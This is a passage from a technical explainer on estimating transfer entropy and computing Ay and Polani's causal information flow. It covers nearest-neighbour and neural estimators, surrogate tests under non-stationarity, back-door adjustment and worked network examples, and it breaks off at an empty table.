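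KSG assumes that the probability density is roughly constant within the box around each point, which is not true when the variables are strongly dependent. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) gives the example of points that lie along a narrow diagonal strip, leaving most of the box empty. Long histories are also a problem, because even the nearest neighbours are far away in a high-dimensional space. Andrews and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour methods need exponentially more samples as the dimension of the conditioning variables grows. For recordings that combine discrete and continuous variables, *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) adapts the neighbour counts.

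### Neural estimators

Neural estimators replace the estimation of probabilities with a task on which one can train a network. Many of them rely on a formula by Donsker and Varadhan for relative entropy, here in nats:

D(P‖Q) = max over f of { average of f under P − ln(average of eᶠ under Q) }

The function f scores each sample, and the expression is large when samples from P score high and samples from Q score low. A neural network can serve as f, with training adjusting its weights to increase the expression. With unlimited data, a network that falls short of the best f gives a value that is too low.

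*Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (Tsur, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) describes DINE, a directed information estimator that trains two recurrent networks, which read a series step by step and keep a memory of it. One receives only the target, and the other receives both the target and the source. Each learns to distinguish the target's actual next value from a value drawn at random from the target's range. The better a network can predict the target, the higher its score, so the difference between the two scores estimates how much the source adds. Delaying the source by one step makes the result an estimate of transfer entropy.

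Tsur and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the statistical properties of the series do not change over time and one long recording is representative of the process. The proof doesn't establish how long the recording must be. *Directed Information*, a 2026 survey, adds that DINE has no guarantees for finite samples and often needs its architecture and training settings tuned. Because the estimate is the difference between two imperfect values, it can be too high or too low, and even negative.

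*TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) uses the same formula but replaces recurrent networks with transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer's attention mechanism weights all the past states in a window at once, which suits influences with long delays. Like other estimators based on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, TREET can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the amount of information it measures. Estimators that compare two predictive models, like Barnett and Bossomaier's, avoid this limit. When the data are text, the two models can be language models.

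TENDE, the method of Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026), in *TENDE*, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. Training adds random noise to the target's next value and asks the network to recover the noise. In some training steps the network receives both pasts. In others it receives only the target's past, with the source's past set to zero and a marker that says so. Recovering the noise is equivalent to learning the score, the direction in which the next value becomes more probable and how steeply its log-probability rises. If the source is irrelevant, the score is the same with and without it. Otherwise the two scores s differ, and the transfer entropy in nats is the squared difference added up over all noise levels τ:

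T(X→Y) ≈ ∫ ½ g(τ)² · average of ‖s(y | both pasts) − s(y | target's past)‖² dτ

Here g(τ) sets how fast noise enters at each level. This form of the estimate can't be negative because it uses a squared difference. One network supplies both scores, and any error they share cancels. The estimate can still be too high or too low if their errors differ.

### How accurate the neural estimators are

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested TENDE on two simulated systems whose transfer entropy they could calculate exactly. In one, the target depends linearly on the source's last value. In the other, the target follows the source's last value only if the target's own last value was above a threshold. They averaged each result over five runs, each with new data and a newly trained network. With one-dimensional series, the estimates approached the true value as the recording grew from 500 to 10,000 steps.

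They then raised the dimension to 70, either by adding dimensions of pure noise, which leaves the true value unchanged, or by stacking 35 independent copies of the system, which multiplies it by 35. The table gives the results for the joint system, in nats, in the direction of influence.

| Estimator | Noise added, 10,000 steps | 35 copies, 10,000 steps | 35 copies, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
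| True value | 0.42 | 14.53 | 14.53 |
| TENDE (best variant) | 0.36 | 6.94 | 10.86 |
| AGM, a fitted model of a fixed form | 0.31 | 6.79 | 6.50 |
| MINE, a Donsker–Varadhan estimator | 0.15 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| NPEET, a nearest-neighbour estimator | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| TREET | −3.52 | −0.63 | −1.08 |

TENDE was the most accurate in all three columns, but with 35 copies it was still 52% too low at 10,000 steps and 25% too low at 50,000. It did worse on the linear system with added noise, where the true value was 0.13 nats and its four variants gave 0.20 to 0.25. MINE gave 0.06, which was slightly closer than any of them. In the direction without influence, TENDE's variants gave 0.05 to 0.07, so an estimate of 0.05 nats in such a high dimension is not by itself evidence of influence.

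Transfer entropy cannot be negative, so TREET's negative values show that its training failed. The comparison may be unfair to TREET, because Galeano Muñoz and colleagues ran the competing methods with default settings and had to shorten TREET's training on the longest recordings after it became numerically unstable. TENDE is also slow, taking about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for one pair of one-dimensional series with 10,000 steps.

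The true transfer entropy of real data is unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues applied TENDE to 1,200 samples of the heart and breath recording that Schreiber had used, and found two to three times as much transfer from breath to heart as from heart to breath. They describe this as consistent with Schreiber's result, but Schreiber found more transfer from heart to breath. The two analyses used different estimators and different target histories, so it remains uncertain which influence is stronger in this recording.

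TENDE requires a new network for every choice of history lengths. ATEMPO, the delay-finding method from the previous section, trains a single network by varying the history lengths during training and hiding the states that the current choice leaves out. Andrews and colleagues report that this network had a mean relative error of 8.3% on simulated systems, where other methods needed 18 fits to cover the same grid of history lengths. Using one network also helps with finding delays, because errors from separate fits do not cancel when one subtracts their results.

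### Testing against surrogate data

An estimate of 0.02 bits may reflect a weak influence or only sampling bias. To tell which, an analyst applies the same estimator to surrogate data in which the link between source and target has been removed. The simplest method shuffles the source's states at random and leaves the target unchanged. If at most 9 of 200 surrogates give a value at least as high as the original, the result is significant at about the 5% level (10/201, counting the original as one of the possible arrangements).

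The surrogates can also be used to correct the estimate. The transfer entropy from a shuffled source should be zero, so whatever remains is bias, and subtracting it from the original estimate gives the "effective" transfer entropy. *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* (2026) describes this correction for a generalized form of the measure.

A good surrogate destroys the link between the source's history and the target's next state and preserves everything else. One should shuffle the source rather than the target, because shuffling the target would also destroy the dependence of its next state on its own past, and the comparison would no longer isolate the source. If the source history has several states, they should move together as a block. A circular shift cuts the source series at a random point and swaps the two pieces, which preserves almost all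 of its order in time. For discrete data, one can also shuffle source states only among time steps with the same target history. This preserves any relation between the source and the target's past, which may exist even if the source has no influence on the target's next state.

The number of surrogates limits how strict the test can be. With 200 surrogates, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005. An analyst who tests 20 pairs of series and wants a 5% chance of any false alarm needs a threshold of 0.0025 for each pair, which requires at least 400 surrogates.

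### When the data change over time

All these estimators pool observations from different times, which assumes that the series are stationary, meaning that their statistical properties don't change over time. Agents in training violate this assumption. Suppose that a source agent and a target agent never interact, and that both choose between 0 and 1 at random during the first half of training and always choose 0 during the second. Within each half, the source's choices don't help predict the target's. In the pooled data they do, because a 1 from the source can only come from the first half, when the target may also choose 1. For k = l = 1, the pooled transfer entropy is 0.07 bits. Shuffling the source across the whole run spreads its 1s over both halves, so the surrogates give lower values and the test wrongly detects an influence.

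Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. Their agents learned by trial and error in a public goods game, where each player decides whether to cooperate, and in a coordination game, where the payoff depends on how many players arrive together. The agents' rate of random exploration fell from 100% to 2% by round 7,823 of 12,000. For each of 100 random seeds, Papadopoulos and Psannis formed 20 pairs of agents from separate runs, so any influence they detected was a false positive. They estimated transfer entropy by counting, with the Miller–Madow correction and 200 shuffled surrogates.

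| Percentage of unrelated pairs flagged | Public goods, 1 learner per run | Public goods, 4 learners per run | Coordination, 4 learners per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, source shuffled throughout | 100% | not given | 99.95% |
| First 8,000 rounds left out | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Whole run, source shuffled within 32 blocks of time | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Same, with the estimate also conditioned on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

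A sound test would flag about 5%. The circular shift keeps the source's own trend but moves it to the wrong time, so it still flagged 100% in the public goods game and 98.2% in the coordination game. Shuffling within blocks works better because behaviour changes little within 375 rounds, so the surrogates keep the trend and lose only the step-by-step link. It was the only one of the three remedies that reached the 5% level in both games, although none did in the public goods game with four learners.

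The problem also occurs without agents or synchronized schedules. When each agent had its own rate of decay, the false-positive rate stayed at 100%. It was also 100% for independent random sequences whose probability of a 1 fell over time, but only 5.8% for sequences with the same average probability and no trend. When the agents' exploration was fixed at 2% from the start, the rate was still 23.5%, probably because learning itself changes behaviour. Switching to the KSG estimator didn't help either, as it flagged 39 of 40 unrelated pairs in a version with continuous actions.

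Papadopoulos and Psannis also checked whether the methods detect real influence, since a test that rarely reports any influence would also have few false positives. They added a real link to pairs from the public goods game by making the target copy the source's last action in 4% of rounds. Shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of these links, conditioning on time as well detected 58.0%, and leaving out the early rounds detected 48.5%. When the target copied in only 2% of rounds, each method missed more than half of the links. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that there is no influence. The uncorrected test flagged every pair at every link strength, even when no link was added.

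Shuffling within blocks can hide an influence that acts slowly, because much of the influence stays in the surrogates. In one test of such influences, leaving out the early rounds detected 57.5% of the links, while shuffling within blocks detected 43.2%. False positives also return if behaviour changes quickly within a block. Their rate rose to 31.75% when Papadopoulos and Psannis made the probabilities fluctuate faster. To choose a block length, an analyst needs some idea of how fast the series drift. Replacing each series by its step-to-step changes also brought the false-positive rate down to 5.0%, but the result then measures transfer between changes in action rather than between the actions themselves.

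With many repetitions of the same process, the analyst can avoid pooling over time by estimating transfer entropy at each time step from all the repetitions and then averaging over steps. Wollstadt (2017), in *Measuring Information Processing in Neural Data*, developed a version for brain recordings and used graphics processors to handle the heavier computation. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried the approach with 30 to 50 runs per test. It wrongly flagged 3 of 60 unrelated pairs, which is encouraging, but 60 tests are too few to rank it against the less demanding remedies.

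### Selecting sources one at a time

With many possible sources, testing each one alone produces false links through common causes and chains, while conditioning on all the others requires too much data. The greedy search mentioned in the previous section is a compromise. It builds the condition step by step:

1. Start with the past states of the target that improve the prediction of its next state.
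2. For every candidate source state, estimate the conditional mutual information with the next state, given everything selected so far.
3. Take the candidate with the highest value and test it against surrogates. If it passes, add it to the condition and return to step 2. If it fails, stop.
4. Retest each selected state given all the others, and remove those that no longer contribute.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Y copies a monthly coin flip after two months and X copies it after one, but X now makes errors in 10% of months. The flip that Y is about to copy gives 1 bit about Y's next state, and X gives 0.53 bits. The search selects the flip first. X then adds no information, so the search leaves it out. If no one had recorded the coin flips, the search would select X.

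The test in step 3 has to allow for the number of candidates, because the search picks the one with the highest value. Among 100 irrelevant candidates, about five would pass a 5% test by chance. Shuffling all the candidates and comparing the highest real value with the highest shuffled value corrects for this. The search can also miss sources that matter only together. If the next state depends on whether two independent fair coins match, each coin alone gives 0 bits, so the search stops before it tries the pair.

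Wollstadt proposes an approach for large networks that takes less computation. She estimates every pair separately, then looks for links whose delay matches the total delay along an indirect path. If X reaches Z in two steps and Z reaches Y in three, a measured link from X to Y with a delay of five steps may reflect only the indirect path. Her algorithm marks such links as potentially spurious but can't prove that they are.

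### Signs of an unsound estimate

Many errors leave traces that an analyst can check without knowing the true value.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is clearly negative or, for discrete data, higher than the target's entropy | The estimator has failed | Simulate a system with a known value, using the same length and dimension |
| The estimate falls steadily as more of the recording is included | Sampling bias | Repeat on a half and a quarter of the data, and subtract the average of the surrogates |
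| The estimate falls as the target's history grows | The history was too short | Lengthen it until the value levels off, as far as the data allow |
| Almost every pair is significant in both directions | Drift or a common input | Test pairs from separate runs, and compare early and late windows of equal length |
| The result changes with the random seed or the number of neighbours | Too little data or unstable training | Repeat with several settings and report the range |
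| No link is significant | No influence, or a test that is too weak | Add an artificial link of known strength and see whether the test detects it |
| Transfer differs between two conditions | A change in the link or in the source | Compare the source's entropy in both conditions |

The last check matters even when the estimate is accurate. Wollstadt studied two brain areas in ferrets, where transfer entropy fell under anaesthesia. The source area also had less entropy under anaesthesia, so it had less information to transfer. The fall in transfer entropy therefore may not reflect weaker coupling, which is how researchers had often explained such falls.

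## How to compute Ay and Polani's information flow

Even an accurate estimate of transfer entropy describes a system that ran undisturbed, whereas information flow describes how the target responds when someone sets the source. Ay and Polani introduce the idea with the example of finding out where a river's water goes by adding a dye that doesn't occur in the river and looking for it downstream. Similarly, one could track information by injecting random noise at one point in a system. Because the noise is independent of everything else there, any part that later shares information with it must have received that information from the point of injection.

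The analogy fails because amounts of information do not add up the way amounts of dye do. When a dyed stream divides, the dye in the branches adds up to the dye in the stream, and a trace of it is enough to estimate the undisturbed currents. But when a coin flip is sent to two receivers, each gets 1 bit, and together they still have only 1 bit. Ay and Polani conclude that injecting noise is not a suitable direct measure of the flow in the undisturbed system. They instead calculate the effects of interventions in a causal network, and weight each intervention by a probability that also comes from the network.

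### Causal independence

Let A be the source, B the target and S a set of other variables. Imposing S means holding its variables at chosen values by intervention. B is causally independent of A, imposing S, if setting A then makes no difference to B:

p(b | do(a), do(s)) = Σ_a′ p(a′ | do(s)) p(b | do(a′), do(s)) for all a and s

The left side is the distribution of the target after someone sets the source to a. The right side is the average of these distributions over the source's possible values. If each distribution equals the average, they are all the same.

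The condition has to hold even for combinations of a and s that never occur in the undisturbed system. The conditional probability p(b|a,s) is undefined for these combinations, but p(b|do(a),do(s)) is still defined because it comes from the network's rules rather than observed frequencies.

Unlike ordinary independence, causal independence has a direction. *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) gives the example of a message that is encoded by a sender and decoded by a receiver. Changing the original message changes the decoded one, but replacing the decoder with a device that always outputs the same message doesn't change the original.

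### The formula and its factors

Information flow measures how far a system is from causal independence. It is the relative entropy between the two sides of the condition, averaged over the values of A and S:

I(A→B | do(S)) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_a p(a | do(s)) Σ_b p(b | do(a), do(s)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a), do(s)) / Σ_a′ p(a′ | do(s)) p(b | do(a′), do(s)) ]

If S is empty, this becomes

I(A→B) = Σ_a p(a) Σ_b p(b | do(a)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a)) / Σ_a′ p(a′) p(b | do(a′)) ]

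Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019) note in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that deleting the interventions from the second formula leaves the ordinary mutual information. Deleting them from the first leaves the conditional mutual information.

The analyst sets the imposed variables to the values s by intervention, but weights each setting by p(s), the frequency with which those values occur in the undisturbed system.

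The factor p(a|do(s)) determines how the source varies. Raginsky proves that an intervention changes the distribution only of variables downstream of it, so if no imposed variable lies upstream of the source, p(a|do(s)) equals p(a), the source's usual distribution. Otherwise, it is the distribution the source would have after the imposed variables were set to s. The analyst draws source values at random from p(a|do(s)), independently of everything else. Information flow is the mutual information between source and target in this experiment, averaged over s.

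The factor p(b|do(a),do(s)) is the target's response, and it appears as a weight and in the numerator inside the logarithm. The denominator is the target's distribution in the experiment just described, when the source varies at random. This may differ from the target's observed distribution, because randomizing the source disconnects it from its own causes.

The formula depends on the source's distribution, so a cause with a large effect has a low flow if it rarely varies. Schamberg and colleagues use the example of winning the lottery, which greatly affects what a person spends. If one person in a million wins, the entropy of winning is about 0.00002 bits, and the flow from winning to spending can't be higher than that. Suppose every winner spends more than some amount and nobody else does. For a winner, the relative entropy inside the average is log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits, but the formula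 multiplies it by one millionth. Schamberg and colleagues therefore propose reporting the value for each setting of the source separately, which they call the specific total effect. The average of these values is the total information flow.

Information flow also includes information that the source only passes on. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, describe three people who write a document in turn, each adding one section. The second writer contributed one section but could have changed two. Information flow measures influence by what the source could have changed, so a part that only relays a signal can have as much flow to the target as the part that generated it.

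### The procedure

The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw the causal network, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.
2. Choose the source, the target and the variables to impose. To measure the total flow, along all paths, impose nothing. To measure the direct flow, impose enough variables to block every indirect path.
3. Find p(s), p(a|do(s)) and p(b|do(a),do(s)) for every combination of values.
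4. For each s, average the target's distributions over the source's values to get the denominator. Then compute the log ratio for each combination and average the results with the weights in the formula.

To compute the direct flow, Lizier and Prokopenko impose all the target's direct causes other than the source, including the target's own past states if they affect its next state. In their cellular automata, computing the direct flow to a cell from its left neighbour therefore requires imposing the current states of the cell and its right neighbour. Lizier and Prokopenko warn against averaging over recorded combinations in step 4, because combinations that never occur in the record can contribute to the flow.

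In the loan model from the first section, setting the postcode to north or south leaves the probability of approval at 0.5. The average is also 0.5, so every log ratio is log₂ 1 = 0 and the flow from postcode to decision is 0 bits, although their mutual information is 0.53 bits. Setting income to high gives an approval probability of 1, and setting it to low gives 0, so the average is again 0.5. Each setting determines the decision and therefore contributes log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, so the flow from income to decision is 1 bit.

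A flow in bits doesn't show whether the source raises or lowers the target. In the drug study by Pearl and colleagues, half of the patients took the drug, and the recovery rate would be 0.832 if everyone took it and 0.782 if no one did. The average is 0.807, and the flow from drug to recovery is

½ D(0.832‖0.807) + ½ D(0.782‖0.807) = 0.003 bits

where each number stands for a distribution with that rate of recovery. The mutual information in the raw data is about as small, even though the raw data make the drug look harmful and the interventions show that it helps. Anyone who needs the sign of an effect should report the two recovery rates alongside the flow.

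### When observational data suffice

The most direct way to find p(b|do(a),do(s)) is to intervene in the system and record what happens. If the system's rules are known, Lizier and Prokopenko describe how to work out the result of an intervention from them instead. When neither is possible, the analyst has to derive the interventional probabilities from observations, which requires knowing the causal network.

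In the simplest case, where no common cause links the source to the target, the total flow equals the mutual information between them. Ay and Polani show this for the flow from an earlier stretch to a later one in a chain where each state depends only on the one before. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) proves a similar result for a network in which independent factors generate the input to a classifier. The flow from some of the factors to the classifier's output, with the other factors imposed, equals the conditional mutual information.

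When there is a common cause, back-door adjustment may still give the answer. A back-door path is a path between source and target that begins with an arrow into the source. The loan model has one for the postcode: postcode ← wealth → income → decision. The analyst looks for a set of recorded variables U that meets two conditions, which *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* states as follows:

1. No variable in U is a descendant of the source.
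2. U blocks every back-door path from the source to the target.

U blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path where two arrowheads don't meet. A variable where two arrowheads do meet blocks the path by itself, provided that neither it nor any of its descendants is in U. If both conditions hold, the adjustment formula from the drug study applies, with U in place of gender:

p(b | do(a)) = Σ_u p(b | a, u) p(u)

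With imposed variables, the same formula applies to the source and the imposed variables taken together.

Income blocks the back-door path in the loan model, so the probability of approval after setting the postcode to the north is

p(approve | north, high) × 0.5 + p(approve | north, low) × 0.5 = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

This agrees with the result of rewriting the postcode on every form. Wieczorek and Roth (2019) point out in *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* that the source's direct causes, if recorded, are another set that always works. In the loan model, that set would be wealth.

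The back-door conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes a later criterion that identifies all the sets for which the adjustment formula is valid. It also covers front-door adjustment, which can work even if a hidden common cause affects both source and target. Front-door adjustment needs a recorded variable M through which all of the source's influence passes. The hidden cause must not affect M directly. The analyst first finds how the source changes M, then how M changes the target while adjusting for the source:

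p(b | do(a)) = Σ_m p(m | a) Σ_a′ p(b | a′, m) p(a′)

Researchers rarely use it in practice, according to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*. An analyst can also record proxies, which are variables that carry information about the hidden cause. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes how to rewrite the adjustment formula in terms of recorded variables using suitable proxies.

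Without such help, a hidden common cause makes the flow impossible to determine. In *Estimating Causal Effects by Bounding Confounding*, Geiger, Janzing and Schölkopf consider a source and a target that always have the same value. The target may be copying the source, or both may be copying a hidden variable. Both cases produce the same records, but if the shared value is a fair coin flip, the total flow is 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second.

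Even if the analyst has recorded the common cause U, the adjustment formula requires that every value of the source can occur with every value of U. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) sets out this assumption, called positivity. The loan model's second city violates it because income and postcode always match there. Geiger and colleagues note that back-door adjustment in general fails when the source is a fixed function of the variable one adjusts for.

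Partial knowledge can still give a lower limit. For a source A, a target B and a common cause U of both, Geiger and colleagues prove that

I(A→B | do(U)) ≥ I(A;B) − I(A;U)

Suppose the mutual information between source and target is 0.53 bits, and we know the hidden cause shares at most 0.1 bits with the source. The information flow from source to target, imposing the hidden cause, is then at least 0.43 bits. This supports the common intuition that a strong association is evidence of influence, but only if we have independent reason to think the confounding is weak.

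### Which paths can carry flow

Ay and Polani's main theorem links causal independence to the network's directed paths, on which all the arrows point from source to target. If every directed path from A to B passes through S, then B is causally independent of A, imposing S, whatever rules the individual variables follow. If some directed path avoids S, then there are rules for which B is not causally independent of A, imposing S.

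To prove the first half, Ay and Polani collect all the variables that A can reach along directed paths that avoid S. These do not include B. The distribution of B after the intervention is a sum of products of the variables' rules. In this sum, the rules of the collected variables add up to 1 and drop out. None of the remaining variables has a parent among the collected ones, because then A could reach it too. The value of A therefore does not appear in the remaining formula.

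The second half needs only one example for each network. In this example, each variable along a directed path from A to B that avoids S has the same value as the one before it, and every other variable outside A and S is set by a fair coin flip. Any value someone gives to A then reaches B.

So if the flow from A to B imposing S is positive, there must be a directed path from A to B that avoids S. Positive mutual information does not guarantee such a path.

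The flow can also be 0 when a directed path exists, because a path that could carry information may not do so under the system's actual rules. Schamberg and colleagues discuss a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but pregnancy also raises it, so the pill may lower the risk by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancelled exactly, setting whether someone takes the pill would not change the distribution of thrombosis, and the total flow would be 0 despite two directed paths.

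Flow can also be zero because some values never occur. Suppose a target copies the source when a switch is on and ignores it when the switch is off, and the switch is always off. The flow from source to target with the switch imposed is 0, because the setting at which the source matters has zero weight. Ay and Polani note that zero flow guarantees causal independence only if every value of the imposed variables has positive probability. Every source value must also have positive probability given the imposed values, although their 2006 text doesn't list this condition. For example, a source that never varies has zero flow even to a target that would copy any change in it.

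### The diamond network

Ay and Polani illustrate the difference between correlation and causation with a diamond-shaped network of four variables. W is a fair coin flip, X and Y each copy W, and both feed into Z. In the first version, Z is the exclusive or (XOR) of X and Y, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. In the undisturbed system, X and Y always match, so Z is always 0. No variable can carry information about a constant, so the conditional mutual information between W and Z given Y is 0.

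The flow from W to Z imposing Y is different because setting Y cuts its link with W, while X still copies W. Y doesn't cause W, so p(w|do(y)) is p(w), which is 1/2 for each value. The four combinations of W and Y values are equally likely.

| Y set to | W set to | X | Z | Probability of this Z after setting both | Average over the values of W | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
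| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The average is 1 bit. W and Y differ in the second and third rows, which never happens without an intervention, and Z becomes 1 only in those rows.

X and Y share 1 bit of mutual information because both copy W, but the information flow from X to Y is 0 because no directed path connects them.

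In the second version of the network, Ay and Polani keep W, X and Y the same and compare two mechanisms for Z. Under the first mechanism, Z copies X regardless of Y. Under the second, Z copies X if X and Y match and is set by a fair coin flip if they differ. X and Y always match in the undisturbed system, so both mechanisms produce the same observations, in which all four variables are equal.

Under the first mechanism, setting X determines Z, and each value of Z has an average probability of 1/2. The flow from X to Z with Y imposed is therefore log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

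For the second mechanism, first set Y to 0. If X is set to 0 too, Z is certain to be 0. If X is set to 1, Z is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The average probability of Z = 0 is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4, and that of Z = 1 is 1/4. The two settings of X contribute

X = 0: log₂ [ 1 / (3/4) ] = 0.415 bits

X = 1: ½ log₂ [ (1/2) / (3/4) ] + ½ log₂ [ (1/2) / (1/4) ] = −0.292 + 0.5 = 0.208 bits

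Their average is 0.31 bits. Setting Y to 1 gives the same result with the values of X and Z exchanged, so the flow is 0.31 bits.

The same method gives the other flows into Z.

| | Z copies X | Z flips a coin if X and Y differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between X and Z | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Conditional mutual information between X and Z, given Y | 0 | 0 |
| Total flow from X to Z | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
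| Flow from X to Z, imposing Y | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Flow from Y to Z, imposing X | 0 | 0.31 bits |

Under the first mechanism, only X influences Z, while under the second, X and Y influence it equally. Recorded data can't be used to distinguish the two mechanisms, however long the recording, because they differ only in how they respond when X and Y differ.

### Why imposing a variable can raise or lower the flow

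Imposing a variable lowers the flow if it blocks a path that carries information. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, the source has two parts, X₁ and X₂. The target receives a copy of X₁ directly and a copy of X₂ through an intermediate variable Y. The total flow is the entropy of the source, which is 2 bits if the parts are independent fair coin flips. Imposing Y blocks the path from X₂, which reduces the flow to the entropy of X₁, or 1 bit.

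Imposing a variable raises the flow if that variable was hiding the source's effect. In the XOR diamond, the total flow from W to Z is 0 because W's value reaches Z along both paths and cancels itself out. Fixing Y removes one copy and raises the flow to 1 bit. Under the coin-flipping mechanism, Y varies independently of the value set for X when Y is not imposed, so it acts as noise that hides part of X's effect. Fixing Y at a known value removes this noise and raises the flow from 0.19 to 0.31 bits.

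For these reasons, the total flow minus the flow that remains after imposing an intermediate variable is not the amount that passes through that variable. In the XOR diamond, this difference is −1 bit. In the example with the two-part source, if X₂ always equals X₁, the total flow and the flow imposing Y are both 1 bit. Their difference is 0, although a full bit also reaches the target through Y.

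Imposing a variable upstream of the source can lower the flow without blocking any path from source to target. Suppose we impose W instead of Y in the diamond where Z copies X. Because X copies W, p(x|do(w)) puts all its weight on a single value, so X no longer varies and the flow from X to Z is 0, even though X alone determines Z. Ay and Polani describe the direct flow as the flow when every variable other than source and target is imposed, but this would include W and also give 0. It is safer to impose only the variables needed to block the indirect paths, and to check that the source still varies afterwards.

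Ay later raised a more general concern in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020). Interventions perturb the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes flows in the unperturbed system. He adds that information flow can't be expected to obey a chain rule. For mutual information, the information two inputs jointly provide about an output equals the information from the first plus the information from the second given the first. In the XOR diamond, the joint flow from X and Y to Z is 0, because the formula varies X and Y as they vary naturally, always together. The flow from X alone is also 0, but the flow from Y imposing X is 1 bit, so the two terms sum to 1 bit while the joint flow is 0.

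Ay's alternative works without interventions. Before calculating how much information an input provides about the output, it merges all values of that input that affect the output in the same way, whatever the other inputs are. In the loan model, north and south merge into a single value because the bank's rule doesn't use the postcode. The postcode then contributes 0 bits and income, given the postcode, contributes 1 bit, whereas ordinary mutual information divides the same total into 0.53 and 0.47 bits. Ay developed the measure only for networks in which several inputs feed a single output. The analyst must still know the mechanism, because deciding which values to merge requires knowing how the output responds to every combination of inputs, including those missing from the record.

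## When prediction and intervention give different answers

An unrecorded common cause can produce the same transfer entropies as a strong one-way influence, even between two variables that don't affect each other. In the example of the monthly coin flip, X copies each flip after one month and Y copies it after two, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, the maximum for a target with two states. The transfer entropy from Y to X is 0, because neither series contains the flip that X is about to copy.

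The information flow from X to Y is 0. Whether someone sets X to 0 or 1, Y still copies the coin and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every log ratio in the formula is log₂ 1 = 0. Both numbers are correct, because observing X is enough to predict Y perfectly even though setting X has no effect on Y.

*Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) describes the same error in a more realistic setting. It compares two simulated three-variable systems with the same energy landscape in X and Y. In both, the transfer entropy suggests a one-way influence from X to Y. Interventions lead to the same conclusion in one system, but in the other, setting X affects Y only over much shorter times than the transfer entropy indicates. Over longer times, the third variable drives both X and Y, which an analyst who recorded only those two would not know.

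### Two systems with the same data

Transfer entropy can also be zero when the influence is as strong as possible. Ay and Polani compare two systems, each made of two series, X and Y, that start with opposite values. In the copying system, each series copies the other's last value. In the inverting system, each series inverts its own last value, and the two never interact. Both systems produce the same records, alternating between (0, 1) and (1, 0). X's past always predicts its next value, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is 0 in both.

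Ay and Polani's 2006 text also gives the information flow from Y's past to X's next state when X's past is imposed. The flow is reported as 1 bit for the copying system and 0 for the inverting system. These values match intuition, but the formula gives 1 bit only if the imposed past is a single step long.

Suppose first that we impose only X's present state, Xₖ. In the copying system, Yₖ doesn't depend on Xₖ, so it is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. X's next state equals Yₖ, so each value of Yₖ gives log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, and the flow, which is the average over these values, is 1 bit. In the inverting system, Xₖ alone determines X's next state, so the flow is 0.

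If we impose X's last two states, the flow in the copying system changes to 0. The source Yₖ is a copy of Xₖ₋₁, which is now fixed, so Yₖ no longer varies. The same happens in the diamond network when we impose W. Yet X would still follow any other value that someone gave to Yₖ. Imposing any longer past of X also gives a flow of 0.

Niemiro (2024), in *Probabilistic and Graphical Models of Causality*, explains that if arrows lead from the target back to the source, the weights p(a|do(s)) can depend on the target, so the measure also includes the target's influence on the source. This easily happens when the source covers several time steps, because earlier states of the target can affect later states of the source.

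An example that Ay later took from the 2008 article avoids this. In that system, Y determines both its own next state and X's, and X affects nothing. Imposing X's past, however many steps of it, therefore can't fix Y. At full coupling, the transfer entropy is 0 and the flow is 1 bit. Ay's revised measure, which merges input values that have the same effect on the target, also gives 1 bit. It handles the copying system correctly too, because X's next state there doesn't depend on X's past, so all values of that past merge into one.

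| Influence of Y on X | Copying system | Inverting system |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow, imposing X's present state | 1 bit | 0 |
| Information flow, imposing two or more of X's states | 0 | 0 |
| Ay's revised measure, any history length | 1 bit | 0 |

The imposed set should therefore contain the target's other direct causes and nothing earlier. The rule for transfer entropy is the opposite, because a longer target history protects against false transfer. Imposing that same long history when calculating the flow may remove the influence that the flow is supposed to measure.

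### A source that changes slowly

The two measures can also differ only in degree. Niemiro calculates both for a source that keeps its last value with probability a, and a target that copies the source one step later with probability b. Let h(b) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability b. The information flow is 1 − h(b), regardless of a. The transfer entropy is at most h(c) − h(b), where c is the probability that the target repeats its own last state.

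| Source keeps its value | Target copies correctly | Transfer entropy, at most | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
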